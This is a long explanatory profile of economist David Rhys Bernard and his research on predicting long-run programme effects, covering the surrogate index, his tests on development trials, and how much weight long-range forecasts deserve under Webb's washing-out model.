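# David Rhys Bernard: from development economics to forecasting research

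## Education, research posts and the move to long-run questions

David Rhys Bernard is an economist who studies how well people can predict the effects of an action many years ahead. He completed a doctorate at the Paris School of Economics in 2023 and worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. He has worked at Coefficient Giving since January 2024, according to its staff page *David Bernard*. The grantmaker was called Open Philanthropy when he joined.

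In much of his research, he applies a method for estimating effects to cases where an experiment has already measured the effect, then calculates how far off the method's estimates are. In the rest, he studies how much weight estimates of effects in 20 or 200 years should have in decisions, given that such estimates are often wrong.

Bernard trained as a development economist, and development economists want to know whether a cash grant or a school programme still makes a difference a decade later. Longtermists also care about long-run effects, because they hold that effects on the far future are a main consideration, or the main one, in deciding what to do. The philosopher Christian Tarsney puts the view more strongly, saying that someone who wants to do as much good as possible should focus mainly on improving the very long-run future.

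### From Warwick to a doctorate in Paris

According to Fulbright's profile *David Bernard*, Bernard took a first degree in philosophy, politics and economics at the University of Warwick, then a master's in public policy and development at the Paris School of Economics. He stayed in Paris for his PhD. The school's page *David Rhys Bernard* lists his year of registration as 2018/2019, his supervisor as Marc Gurgand of the French research agency CNRS, and his fields as microeconometrics (the statistical study of data on individuals, households and firms) and the evaluation of public policies in developing countries.

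The standard tool in that second field is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns people to a treatment or a control group by chance, so that later differences can be credited to the treatment. Trials measure different outcomes, such as wages or test scores, so economists often convert the results to standard deviation (SD) units to compare them, dividing the treatment effect by the spread of the outcome in the control group. In a forum comment listed with *David Rhys Bernard's Quick takes*, Bernard wrote that a gain of 0.3 SD in IQ is 4.5 points, which he thought enough to produce meaningful differences in income. Psychology's rules of thumb would call such an effect small, and he attributed those rules to a literature full of inflated results.

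In his thesis, "Using experiments to evaluate non-experimental methods", he used these trials to test statistical methods that don't rely on an experiment. Researchers often have no experiment and must use such methods, which need stronger assumptions. To check a method against an RCT, a researcher hides part of the experimental data, uses the method to estimate the effect from the rest, and compares that estimate with the experimental one.

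### How the long run became the question

Bernard has given reasons for working on long-run prediction but not a full account of how he came to it, so we have to infer that from his reasons and the dates.

He had come into contact with effective altruism, the movement in which longtermism took shape, by the middle of his doctorate at the latest. Fulbright lists earlier work for Rethink Priorities, Giving What We Can (whose members pledge part of their income to charity) and the Centre for Effective Altruism, alongside Academics Stand Against Poverty and the United Nations Development Programme. It does not date these jobs, so it is unclear from them whether his interest in the far future came before his PhD topic or grew out of it.

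The earliest dated sign of Bernard's move to long-run questions is from 2019, when the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, awarded him the paper prize of its Early Career Conference Programme. The winning paper, *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, 2020), tested a method for predicting long-run effects from short-run outcomes. The institute issued it as a working paper in 2020 and gave his affiliation as the Paris School of Economics. A later working paper with the same title (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) extended the test to nine RCTs. The institute listed Jojo Lee and Victor Yaneng Wang as its own researchers on that paper and Bernard under Rethink Priorities. His documented links to the institute are the conference programme, the prize and the two working papers, and do not include a job there.

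Bernard explained his motive most clearly in a talk during his doctoral years. Tarsney had spoken on whether anyone can predict effects thousands or millions of years out. Bernard agreed that such effects matter but argued for starting with what he called "short long-term impacts". Economists did not yet know whether they could predict outcomes even five, ten or 20 years ahead, and he wanted to see the method work over ten years before anyone tried it over 100.

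He also thought the shorter range was important in itself. His example was deworming, which the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends mostly because of one RCT. That trial found that treating children for worms still affected their income and food consumption 15 years later. Few trials run that long, because researchers must keep track of thousands of people for many years. The discussant at the talk pointed out that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates often depend on whether a benefit lasts five years or 20. The evidence on this is thin and mixed. In a cash transfer programme in Uganda, recipients and non-recipients had converged after nine years, but some programmes that combine assets or cash with training for the very poor have had lasting effects.

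The argument for testing ten years before 100 is persuasive for effects like these, which spread through many channels and may fade. If economists cannot trace a school subsidy's effects for a decade, a confident claim about its effects in a century deserves little trust. Tracing them for a decade would not justify the longer claim either. The argument seems weaker for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Extinction does not fade, so its consequences in 1,000 years are in one respect easier to predict than those of a school subsidy. It is still hard to say whether a given action makes extinction less likely.

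By late 2020 Bernard was explicitly connecting his research to longtermism. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* grant report (2020) records a grant to him of up to $55,000 to test how the accuracy of impact forecasts varies with their time horizon. His application started from a common objection to longtermism, that the long-term effects of our actions are "essentially impossible to predict".

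The objection concerns expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so a very large future can outweigh sizeable benefits today even when the chance of affecting it is slim. But if nobody can say whether the chance is one in a million or one in a trillion, or whether the action helps at all, the expected value can't be calculated, however large the future is. Bernard proposed measuring how quickly predictions get worse over longer periods, which is possible at least for the years covered by trial data.

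Bernard later said he worked on the predictability of long-run effects because it was "an important crux" for him. In the same comment, he added that the issue seems to matter more to people who lean towards near-term causes than to those who lean longtermist. He did not explain why, but one plausible reason is that someone who believes the future holds astronomical value can cut an estimate a thousandfold and still have a very large number, while someone choosing between two health programmes cannot.

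### Development reports and a forecasting study

While this research was under way, Bernard also wrote about global development for Rethink Priorities. His author page there lists three such reports, on charter cities, lead exposure and land redistribution. They survey existing evidence to help a funder choose what to fund.

He wrote the charter cities report with Jason Schukraft, a philosopher who was a senior research manager at Rethink Priorities before moving to Open Philanthropy in April 2022, according to the grantmaker's staff page *Jason Schukraft*. A charter city is a new city with its own rules of government. They divide its possible value into three parts: higher incomes for people in and around the city, the spread of successful policies to the rest of the country, and lessons for the whole world. They conclude that charter cities are unlikely to beat GiveWell's top charities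 at directly improving wellbeing. Those direct benefits are the easiest to estimate, while the benefits from imitation and learning would come later and less directly. Bernard estimated that the original report, which went to Open Philanthropy, took 100 hours, and that the two of them spent another 10 to 15 hours on the public version.

In its report on lead exposure, Rethink Priorities puts the social cost at around $5–10 trillion a year. Most of this comes from neurological damage and lost IQ, which reduce people's income later in life. The figure is therefore partly a long-run prediction of how harm today will affect earnings years later. Rethink Priorities names informal battery recycling, household paint, adulterated food and cookware made from scrap metal as important sources, though it is unclear how much each contributes. Rough early estimates suggested that some ways of reducing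 exposure could be at least as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities.

Land redistribution, in which a government breaks up large farms and gives the land to tenants or landless peasants, looked less promising. Past efforts succeeded mostly after a revolution, a war or independence, and with heavy support such as roads, fertiliser subsidies and cheap credit. The main benefit appears to be higher yields, but redistribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for those. The funder had asked for the report because it was interested in the book *How Asia Works* and wanted the book's section on land checked. Bernard did not want to take the subject much further because he saw no clear funding opportunities and the evidence on whether smaller farms yield more was ambiguous.

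During his doctorate he also won a Fulbright award for economics at the University of California, Berkeley. Fulbright said he planned to develop his methods for estimating long-term impacts and to continue in academia. He did develop the methods, but in August 2023, two weeks before his defence, he reported that he had left academia and started at Rethink Priorities (Bernard, 2023).

That remark comes from a progress report to Manifund, a platform on which funders buy shares in charitable projects. The report covered a forecasting study, funded mostly by the Long-Term Future Fund, that became a chapter of the thesis. Bernard asked academics, members of the public and people with forecasting experience to predict the short-run and long-run effects that RCTs had found. Almost all earlier forecasting research, he noted, had dealt with states of the world. Predicting next year's school enrolment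 is an example. Predicting how much a cash grant will change enrolment is harder to score, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and an RCT is one of the few ways to learn the difference.

Academics and forecasters both did better than the public on every measure. Forecasters also beat academics on Bernard's preferred measure, the log score, which is based on the whole range of outcomes a person considered possible and how likely they thought each was. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far their central guesses were from the true effect. Bernard interprets this to mean that forecasters are better at judging the range of likely effects but no better at picking the most likely one. All three groups were overconfident, though forecasters were the least so.

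Bernard recruited fewer than the 30 forecasters he had aimed for and spent only $1,100 of the $3,000 from Manifund. He had offered $50 an hour and concluded that he would pay at least $100 next time. The differences were still large enough to detect despite the small sample, but the people who accepted $50 an hour may not be typical of experienced forecasters. Their advantage over academics also depends on the choice of scoring rule.

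Bernard defended the thesis on 12 September 2023. The Paris School of Economics lists the jury as Rachel Glennerster (University of Chicago), Julian Jamison (University of Exeter Business School), Karen Macours (the French research institute INRAE) and Edward Miguel (Berkeley), with Gurgand as supervisor.

### From research to grantmaking

Bernard was a quantitative researcher on the Worldview Investigations Team at Rethink Priorities. He wrote a report there on how uncertainty grows over time and another on the "time of perils", the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. He left for Open Philanthropy within months.

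Despite his interest in forecasting, neither his employers' staff pages nor his own forum profiles mention a post at the Forecasting Research Institute, whose launch announcement included far-future questions among its research priorities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the institute's study of AI and the US economy, does not list him among its 15 authors.

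Open Philanthropy hired Bernard to help prioritise among causes and identify new ones. He now works on what Coefficient Giving calls capacity building for global catastrophic risks, which means supporting people and organisations that work on these risks. His recent writing reflects this job. In *You should turn your project into an organization*, he argues that a formal organisation can outlast its founder and hire people who would never join a loose project.

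Before that he led the cause prioritisation team in the same division, which Open Philanthropy had earlier called its Longtermism team. He ran the cause prioritisation team for its last year, until the leadership closed it. In Bernard's account it "never really achieved product-market fit", because the staff who made grants in each area had more expertise and better contacts than his researchers. He attributed the failure to having a separate research team rather than to the difficulty of predicting the far future. He thought a separate team worked better in global health, where researchers could dig into a new literature and build quantitative models.

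Bernard has also continued the research from his thesis. In a forum discussion about whether studies without random assignment exaggerate the effects of programmes, he cited a paper of his that checks such studies against development RCTs. The best-performing method had an average error of −0.025 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and equivalent to less than half an IQ point. Non-experimental studies therefore do not seem to systematically overstate or understate effects. Individual studies can still have large errors that cancel out in the average, so the result is of limited reassurance to someone relying on a single study. Bernard also noted that the result does not address which studies get published, and journals may still favour those with the largest effects.

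## Predicting long-run effects from short-run data

The idea behind Bernard's thesis, checking non-experimental methods against RCTs, goes back to the economist Robert LaLonde. In 1986 LaLonde took a job-training programme that had been tested in an experiment and estimated its effect again using non-experimental methods common among economists. These estimates often differed from the experimental results.

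*How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?* (Bernard, Bryan and four colleagues, 2024) applies a version of the test to observational studies, which compare participants in a programme with non-participants, without random assignment. It uses 44 development RCTs in which some people did not comply with their assignment. In such a trial, a researcher can compare people who took up the programme with people who did not, as an observational study would, and check the result against the experimental estimate. Because errors that cancel out on average can still be large in a single study, the paper widens the margin of error around an observational estimate. A bigger sample reduces chance error but not bias, so with the wider margin even a study of infinitely many people could reliably detect only effects larger than 0.3 SD, and many worthwhile programmes have smaller effects.

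### How the surrogate index works

Bernard tested the surrogate index, a method for predicting long-run effects. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-run outcomes into one prediction of a long-run outcome. Medical researchers have long used single surrogates, such as tumour size as a stand-in for survival. A single surrogate can mislead because a treatment may change it without changing the outcome that matters. For instance, a clickbait advert raises clicks but not sales. Also measuring time spent on the website will probably reduce the error.

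The method needs two datasets. One is a trial that records who received the treatment and what happened to them in the short run. The other is an observational dataset on different people, which records the same short-run outcomes and also the long-run one. Bernard's example is a cash transfer to parents of eight-year-olds, where the question is whether more of the children will finish high school. Two years after the transfer, researchers know only the children's school enrolment, test scores and height. They then take three steps:

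1. In the observational data, they fit a model that predicts graduation at 18 from enrolment, test scores and height at 10.
2. They apply the model to every child in the trial, in both groups. Each child's predicted chance of graduating is that child's surrogate index.
3. They subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

Written as a formula, with S for a person's surrogates and h(S) for the long-run outcome the model predicts from them:

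estimated long-run effect = average h(S) in the treatment group − average h(S) in the control group

If the model is a linear regression, this reduces to multiplying the treatment's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's slope, then adding the products.

In an invented example, a tutoring programme raises test scores by 0.2 SD after two years. In the observational data, a test score 1 SD higher goes with an adult income 0.4 SD higher, so the estimated effect on income is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 SD. If tutoring also makes children more confident, which nobody measured, and this adds another 0.05 SD to their income, the true effect is 0.13 SD and the estimate is more than a third too low.

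The estimate is correct on average if three assumptions hold:

- **Random assignment.** Chance decides who gets the treatment, so the trial gives the true effect on the surrogates. The method also works without an experiment if the analyst can adjust for every relevant difference between the groups.
- **Surrogacy.** Once we know a person's surrogates and background characteristics, knowing whether they were treated tells us nothing more about their long-run outcome. The treatment must therefore work entirely through the measured surrogates, and no unmeasured factor may influence both the surrogates and the outcome.
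- **Comparability.** People with the same surrogates and background have the same distribution of long-run outcomes in both datasets.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend, and researchers ordinarily cannot test it because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome.

Athey and colleagues ran their own LaLonde-style test on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients. They hid the long-run results for the trial in Riverside and built the index from three other sites. Over nine years, the programme had raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. The surrogate index estimated 6.1 points using only the first six quarters of data. Assuming that the effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect faded. But with only one quarter of data, the index estimated 1.1 points.

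This result is impressive, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. When the researchers dropped surrogacy and kept the other two assumptions, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The comparability assumption failed a direct statistical test in the same data, although the estimate was still close to the truth. To address these problems, the researchers propose a public library of surrogate sets that have matched long-run results in past trials. A set that worked for several job-training programmes would then be a reasonable choice for the next one.

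### Bernard's tests on development trials

In his 2020 working paper, which won the Oxford prize, Bernard tried the method on cash transfers for education in Colombia. The method predicted five-year effects well but ten-year effects poorly. He attributed the poor result to having fewer variables for the longer prediction, and concluded that the method is sensitive to having the right surrogates.

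One programme in one country could not show whether this was typical. In the 2023 paper, Bernard, Jojo Lee and Victor Yaneng Wang used nine development RCTs with results five to 20 years after treatment. Some tested cash transfers or grants in Colombia, Mexico, Sri Lanka and Uganda, or deworming, school uniforms and HIV education in Kenya. The others tested an asset-and-training programme for very poor households in India, psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan, and efforts to delay marriage and empower girls in Bangladesh.

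For each outcome, they hid the long-run data, estimated the long-run effect from earlier survey rounds, and compared that estimate with the trial's own result. In the main analysis, they used the control group as the observational dataset. This made comparability much easier to satisfy than it would be in practice, where the long-run data would normally come from other people in another place or decade. The exercise therefore mainly tests surrogacy, and estimates in a real application could be less accurate. In the four trials with several treatment groups, they also trained the model on one treatment group and tested it on the rest, and found similar bias.

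They compared five ways of building the prediction, including a new one called the M-lasso ("mediation lasso"). An ordinary lasso is a regression that drops weak predictors. It keeps the surrogates that best predict the long-run outcome, but it may discard one that the treatment changed a lot. The M-lasso therefore runs a second lasso in the trial data to find surrogates associated with treatment, then puts every surrogate that either lasso selected into an ordinary regression.

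Every version underestimated the effects on average. The M-lasso's mean error was −0.050 SD against an average true effect of 0.105 SD, so its estimates averaged about half the true effect. A plain regression on every surrogate had almost the same mean error (−0.049), and using only the best-correlated surrogate did slightly worse (−0.059). The choice of algorithm seems to matter much less than what the surveys measured.

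The paper offers two explanations for the underestimates. The first is missing surrogates, as in the tutoring example. If the unmeasured paths mostly push in the same direction as the measured ones, leaving them out makes the estimate too small. The second is that the model's predictions bunch around the average and miss the highest and lowest outcomes. This is less convincing. Any regression prediction varies less than the outcome, because it leaves out whatever the predictors cannot explain. If surrogacy holds, the part left out is the same on average in both groups and cancels when we subtract one group's average from the other's. The paper's results also weaken this explanation, since the model's accuracy in predicting individual outcomes had no clear relationship with the error in the estimated effect.

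The surrogates that the M-lasso selected suggest what future surveys should measure. Some were necessary steps towards the outcome, such as taking the high-school exit exam before entering university. Others were earlier measurements of the outcome itself, such as income after four years when the outcome was income after nine.

Although the surrogate index is biased, it gives more precise estimates than the trials' own long-run results. Its standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary by chance from sample to sample, were on average 52% as large. This is because the prediction leaves out variation in the outcome unrelated to the surrogates, and most of that variation is noise. The authors suggest that a researcher might therefore prefer the surrogate index even when long-run data are available.

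On their figures, that would rarely be a good trade. The M-lasso's bias and its variation across cases together produce a typical error of 0.102 SD, which a larger sample would not remove. If the M-lasso's standard error is 52% of the trial's, its expected squared error is lower than the trial's only when the trial's standard error is above roughly 0.12 SD. A simple trial with two equal groups needs about 280 people to get below that. The smallest of the nine trials had 408 participants, though some of the others assigned whole schools or communities, which makes a trial less precise than one of the same size that assigns individuals. The main reason to use the surrogate index is that the long-run data do not exist yet.

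The average error, ignoring its direction, was 0.059 SD for simple interventions and 0.107 SD for complex ones, but with only 16 treatments the difference could be due to chance. The evidence on whether errors grow with the forecast horizon was also inconclusive, and Bernard returned to that question in a later report.

The choice of trials probably makes the method look better than it is. Researchers tend to run long follow-ups when the early effects were large and looked likely to last, and those cases are easier to predict. However, nobody designed these trials with surrogates in mind, and the method might do better with surveys designed to measure the paths from treatment to outcome.

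### Whether the estimates can serve as a lower bound

Since the method underestimated effects on average, Bernard, Lee and Wang suggest treating its estimates as a reasonable lower bound on a treatment's benefits. If a programme looked worth funding on a surrogate estimate, a funder could go ahead, because the true benefits would probably be larger.

The method underestimates long-run effects on average, but individual estimates can still be too high. Rethink Priorities published Bernard's later report, which uses eight of the nine trials and gives a mean error of −0.047 SD and a standard deviation of 0.133 SD. The 2023 paper, to which the report refers for technical details, defines this standard deviation as variation within and between studies, with sampling error separated out. It therefore describes how much the method's true errors vary, without the exaggeration that sampling error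 would add.

If those errors are roughly normally distributed, with the spread of roughly 0.13 SD given in the 2023 paper's discussion, about 36% of estimates are too high. The paper's M-lasso results are inconsistent with that figure and give a spread of 0.089 SD, which would still make about 29% of estimates too high. The normal curve is only an approximation because the errors have a long negative tail, but the paper notes that some of the biases are zero or positive.

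Using the later report's numbers, a funder who wanted a figure that the true effect would exceed nine times out of ten would have to subtract about 0.12 SD from the surrogate estimate. That is more than the average effect in the nine trials. With the smaller spread, the deduction is about 0.06 SD. The authors also mention adding 0.05 SD to the estimates to correct for the average bias, but only for someone willing to assume that a new study resembles these nine.

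An estimate can also be too high. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, give the example of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel, so an estimate based on viewing overstates how much a change that gets people to watch more will improve retention. In extreme cases, a treatment can even improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome. An estimate for tutoring could be too high for a similar reason. If half of the 0.4 slope between test scores and income reflects family wealth, and tutoring has no unmeasured benefit, the true effect is 0.04 SD, half the estimate of 0.08.

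Bernard's own data probably contain errors of this kind. The M-lasso had a smaller average error without background characteristics such as household wealth (−0.050 SD) than with them (−0.064 SD), although in theory including them should help. The authors attribute this to the omission of wealth, which inflates the slopes and so partly cancels the underestimate from missing surrogates. They advise against relying on the two errors to cancel. By the same reasoning, the average underestimate is the net result of upward and downward errors, and the upward errors could be larger in a new setting.

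*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments*, first posted in 2021, describes another reason estimates of long-run effects can be too high. People in the historical data may have received further treatments after the surrogates were measured, and the model's estimate of the surrogates' effect then includes the resulting gains. For example, if children with good test scores later won scholarships, the model would overstate what higher scores alone would do for children in a new trial. The paper proposes adjusting the historical data for these later treatments.

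The 2023 results also suggest the method overestimates small effects and underestimates large ones. On average across the nine trials, a true effect 1 SD larger corresponded to a surrogate estimate only 0.3 SD larger. If this pattern is real, the lower bound is least reliable for programmes that do little or nothing, the ones a funder most needs to screen out. A model that predicts year-nine income from year-four income could easily overestimate the lasting effect of a gain that fades, like the one from the Ugandan cash grants.

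Part of this pattern may be noise, though. The trial results are estimates too, and when one is high by luck, the corresponding surrogate estimate looks too low. The paper tries to rule this out by plotting the method's error against the trial result. But the error is the surrogate estimate minus the trial result, so the slope of the new plot must equal the old slope minus one. The new plot therefore adds no information, and the true relationship could be closer than 0.3 suggests.

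The lower bound is therefore defensible for the average across many programmes like these nine, but it is unsafe to rely on for any single programme.

### Newer methods and longer horizons

The paper by Athey and colleagues appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in September 2025, six years after the working paper that Bernard had tested. Work in 2026 has focused on what to do when the surrogates are imperfect.

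*A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* may be the most useful part of this work for a funder. It drops the surrogacy assumption but keeps the comparability assumption. An analyst can specify how strongly treatment and the long-run outcome remain related after accounting for the surrogates, and see how the estimate changes. If the analyst doesn't specify this, the method gives a range of possible effects. The paper applies the method to an anti-poverty programme in Pakistan. A range is less convenient than a single lower bound, but it shows how much of the conclusion comes from the assumption.

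Other papers try to fix particular problems. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) use stand-in variables for unmeasured factors like family wealth or free time. On data from Job Corps, an American training programme, their method recovered the experimental result in cases where unmeasured factors biased the standard index. *Long-term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) treats the measured surrogates as imprecise readings of a few underlying traits. In its simulations, methods that shrink or combine many surrogates, including the lasso, did much better than simple screening.

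*Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that uses surrogates only when the expected gain in precision outweighs the estimated bias. Estimating the bias requires the long-run outcome for at least some people in both the treatment and control groups. The procedure could therefore help a researcher whose follow-up survey lost many participants, but not someone who has to make a decision today that depends on effects in 2046.

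This evidence covers at most a few decades. When the 2023 paper came out, a reader on an online forum pointed out that long-run RCTs reach about ten years, and asked what researchers could learn from the method about outcomes in 100 or 1,000 years. The reader suggested trying it on studies in economic history. Bernard agreed that this was a natural extension and described his paper as a test of the medium run. He had looked into suitable datasets during his PhD but lacked the time to pursue the idea, and he invited anyone interested to get in touch.

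A historical test would be harder to interpret than the nine trials. Few events a century ago assigned people to groups by chance, so the benchmark would be uncertain, and it could be hard to tell whether the surrogate estimate or the benchmark was wrong. Comparability would also be much harder to defend, because predicting a child's effect on the world of 2126 from the lives of children born in the 1920s means assuming that schooling, health and income will be related in the next century as they were in the last.

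## How much weight long-range forecasts deserve

A funder may have a surrogate estimate of a programme's effect in ten years and a much rougher estimate of its effect in 200 years. In his 2023 Rethink Priorities report, *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard tries to quantify how much less weight the 200-year estimate should get. He measures how quickly forecasts of RCT results become less accurate as the time horizon grows, then uses that rate in a model by the economist Duncan Webb.

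### Webb's model

In *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, Webb (2021) asks when an action's long-term effects "wash out", meaning they become so hard to predict that the decision should depend on near-term effects.

In the model, someone who wants to do good receives an estimate of an action's benefit in each future year. Each estimate, or signal, is the true benefit plus a random error. The errors average zero, so the signals are unbiased. The variance of the errors, which Webb calls noise, grows with the forecast horizon (the time between the last data used and the outcome forecast). The person also has a prior, their belief before seeing the signal. Bernard sets its average at zero, so a benefit and a harm are equally likely in any year. The person combines the prior with the signal to form the posterior, their updated belief.

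If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions, the expected benefit in the posterior is the signal multiplied by a weight:

weight at horizon t = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise at horizon t)

Suppose a forecaster predicts that a programme will raise incomes by 0.2 SD in 30 years. If the noise variance at 30 years equals the prior variance, the forecast gets a weight of 0.5 and the posterior estimate is 0.1 SD. If the noise variance is nine times the prior variance, the weight is 0.1 and the estimate falls to 0.02 SD.

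Under the formula, someone who cares equally about people in every year still gives distant benefits less weight, because those benefits are more uncertain. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had argued informally that people should not take rough estimates of impact literally. Webb's model extends that advice to estimates that get rougher the further ahead they reach. The size of the discount depends on how fast the noise grows.

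### Measuring how fast errors grow

Bernard estimated that rate from eight of the nine RCTs in his paper with Lee and Wang. For each long-run result, he had several surrogate index forecasts, each using survey data up to a different date. To forecast the effect of deworming on income after ten years, for example, he could use the first two years of data (a horizon of eight years) or the first six (a horizon of four).

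He first removed the bias by adding 0.047 SD, the average underestimate, to every forecast. The mean squared error of a set of forecasts equals the noise plus the square of the bias, so without bias it measures noise alone. He also found no significant sign that the bias changed with the horizon.

Differences in question difficulty can also hide the effect of horizon on accuracy. The accuracy of Open Philanthropy's predictions about its own grants varied little with the horizon, possibly because staff avoided long-range predictions about things that looked especially hard to predict. Bernard therefore compared forecasts of the same result at different horizons, which keeps the difficulty fixed.

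On this comparison, squared error rose by 0.0009 a year (95% confidence interval −0.0013 to 0.0031). When he also compared forecasts across different questions, it rose by 0.0026 a year (−0.0006 to 0.0058), though both intervals include zero.

With squared error growing by 0.0009 a year, the typical error (its square root) is about 0.13 SD after 20 years and 0.2 SD after about 45. The 20-year error is already larger than the average true effect in the nine trials.

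### From errors to weights

For the prior variance, Bernard used 0.054, the variance of the long-run effects measured in the RCTs. After 20 years the noise is 20 × 0.0009 = 0.018, so the weight is 0.054 ÷ (0.054 + 0.018), or 0.75. It falls to 0.5 at 60 years, 0.38 at 100 and 0.1 at 540. Bernard gives 561 years for a weight of 0.1 because his unrounded rate is slightly below 0.0009.

He repeated the calculation with other rates of growth:

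| Assumed growth in squared error | Years until weight is 10% | Years until weight is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred estimate (same question) | 561 | 6,168 |
| Upper end of its interval | 158 | 1,735 |
| Estimate across all questions | 187 | 2,047 |
| Upper end of its interval | 84 | 923 |
| Growth that speeds up | 68 | 337 |
| Growth that slows down | 13,276 | 484,318 |

The introduction to Bernard's report gives 1,600 and 18,000 years for the preferred estimate, but the executive summary and results table give 561 and 6,168 years. The stated inputs yield the lower figures. The introduction in the copy on Rethink Priorities' website still gives the higher ones.

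In the last two rows, the noise grows with the horizon raised to the power 3/2 or 2/3. Bernard had too little data to estimate the shape of the curve, so he chose these powers to see how much the shape matters.

The way noise grows over time matters even more when the benefits are added up. Suppose a signal indicates one unit of benefit every year. With the rounded inputs, the preferred estimate gives a total of about 59 units over the first 100 years and about 1,000 units over a billion years. The billion-year benefit is worth about 17 times the 100-year one, although it lasts ten million times as long. If growth in the noise speeds up, the totals are about 25 and 37 units, and almost all of the value comes from the first few centuries. If growth slows down, they are about 83 and 178,000, and most of the value comes from the far future. Twenty years of data cannot rule out any of these curves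 with much confidence.

### How far to trust the numbers

Bernard calls the preferred estimate his "best case", but the data are also compatible with slower growth. A rise of 0.0002 a year is well inside the confidence interval and would move the 10% point out to about 2,400 years. Bernard tested the upper ends of the intervals but not the lower ends, which are negative and would imply that forecasts improve as they reach further ahead. He reasonably considers that implausible and expects that more data would show a positive rate, but this gives no reason to reject small positive rates.

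He also calls it a "heroic assumption" that the same growth continues indefinitely. The 561-year figure is 28 times the longest horizon in the data.

The forecasts also had an advantage over real ones because they relied mainly on control groups who had already lived through the later years. Someone forecasting today cannot know how a war or a new technology will change the relationship between early and later outcomes. This is probably the best reason to think the true noise grows faster than Bernard's estimate. Another reason, which he acknowledges, is that the choice of trials probably makes the method look better than it is.

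The estimate could be too high because forecasts with shorter horizons usually drew on more survey rounds. Some of the rise in error at longer horizons may therefore come from having less information rather than from looking further ahead.

The weights for the first few years also look too high. Bernard compares forecasts of the same question, which removes each question's average level of error, so his weights reflect only how error grows with the horizon. At five years this gives noise of 0.0045 and a weight of 0.92. But the errors across all horizons had a standard deviation of 0.133, or a variance of about 0.018, which would imply a weight of about 0.75. Adding 0.018 to the noise at every horizon makes the weight fall to 10% only about 20 years sooner, so the change matters to a funder comparing effects two years away with effects ten years away, but hardly matters for the far future.

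#### The prior

Bernard holds the prior variance constant, which assumes that someone who has seen no evidence considers a large effect as likely in 500 years as in five. He thinks the variance probably increases with time, because people know even less about an action's distant effects than about its near ones. If it grew in proportion to the noise, the weight would stay the same at every horizon. If it grew by the same amount as the noise each year, 0.0009, the weight would fall towards one half but never below it. At 561 years the weight would be about 0.53 instead of 0.1.

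A reader of the report argued for the opposite assumption. He thought that, without any information, his actions could have a much greater effect in ten years than in ten million, so the prior variance should shrink. He suspected that the weight would reach 10% in less than 100 years on his preferred prior. Bernard agreed that specifying the prior better would be valuable but was unsure that it was a crucial consideration.

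The reader's objection seems more important than that reply suggests, since the choice of prior can remove the discount or make it several times steeper. The right choice probably depends on the action. A cash grant's effect on its recipients will usually fade, which favours a shrinking variance. A growing variance makes more sense for an action that changes which institutions survive, because its effects could build on each other.

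The prior's average matters too. Bernard defends a prior average of zero for an action picked at random, partly because most social programmes do not work. Someone choosing from a list that a careful researcher has filtered should start higher. In his example, where the signal is 1 and has the same variance as the prior, raising the prior average from zero to 0.5 raises the posterior average from 0.5 to 0.75.

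#### The signals

Bernard could remove the bias from his forecasts only because he knew the trial results. He says that for a forecast about the year 2100, people would have to make a more ad hoc adjustment by subtracting whatever bias they expect.

Asking more forecasters would not remove a bias they all share. Webb's formula corrects only for noise, so part of the bias would stay in the posterior. With a weight of 0.75, for example, a signal that is 0.1 SD too high leaves the posterior 0.075 SD too high.

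The assumption of normal distributions may matter most for longtermism, because it makes the weight independent of the signal's size. If a signal indicates ten million units of benefit and has a weight of 0.1, the posterior estimate is still a million units. With any fixed weight above zero, a large enough signal still gives a large posterior estimate.

The same reader suggested applying the model to the logarithms of the benefits, and Bernard accepted the point. With a prior centred on a benefit of one unit, a weight of 0.1 then turns a signal of ten million units into a median estimate of about five. This version cannot fully replace the original because it cannot represent harmful effects. The same weight can leave a huge estimate almost intact or remove nearly all of it, depending on whether the model uses benefits or their logarithms. Bernard notes that real distributions often have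 fat tails, meaning extreme outcomes are more common than under a normal distribution, and says it is hard to tell in advance how they would change his conclusions.

Rethink Priorities was then building a model to compare the cost-effectiveness of different causes, and some of its estimates relied on projections billions of years ahead. Bernard advised readers to give those estimates less weight than the short-run ones. He added that the model could measure uncertainty about its inputs but not the chance that the model itself was wrong, which might be the larger problem. Some signals already include the forecaster's prior beliefs, so combining them with the prior would count those beliefs twice.

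### Evidence from other forecasts

Few other records can be used to judge whether Bernard's rate is typical. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and most forecasts had no simple baseline to show whether the question had been easy. Bernard's data avoid these problems because every forecast is a number with a known answer, but the data cover only one field and 20 years.

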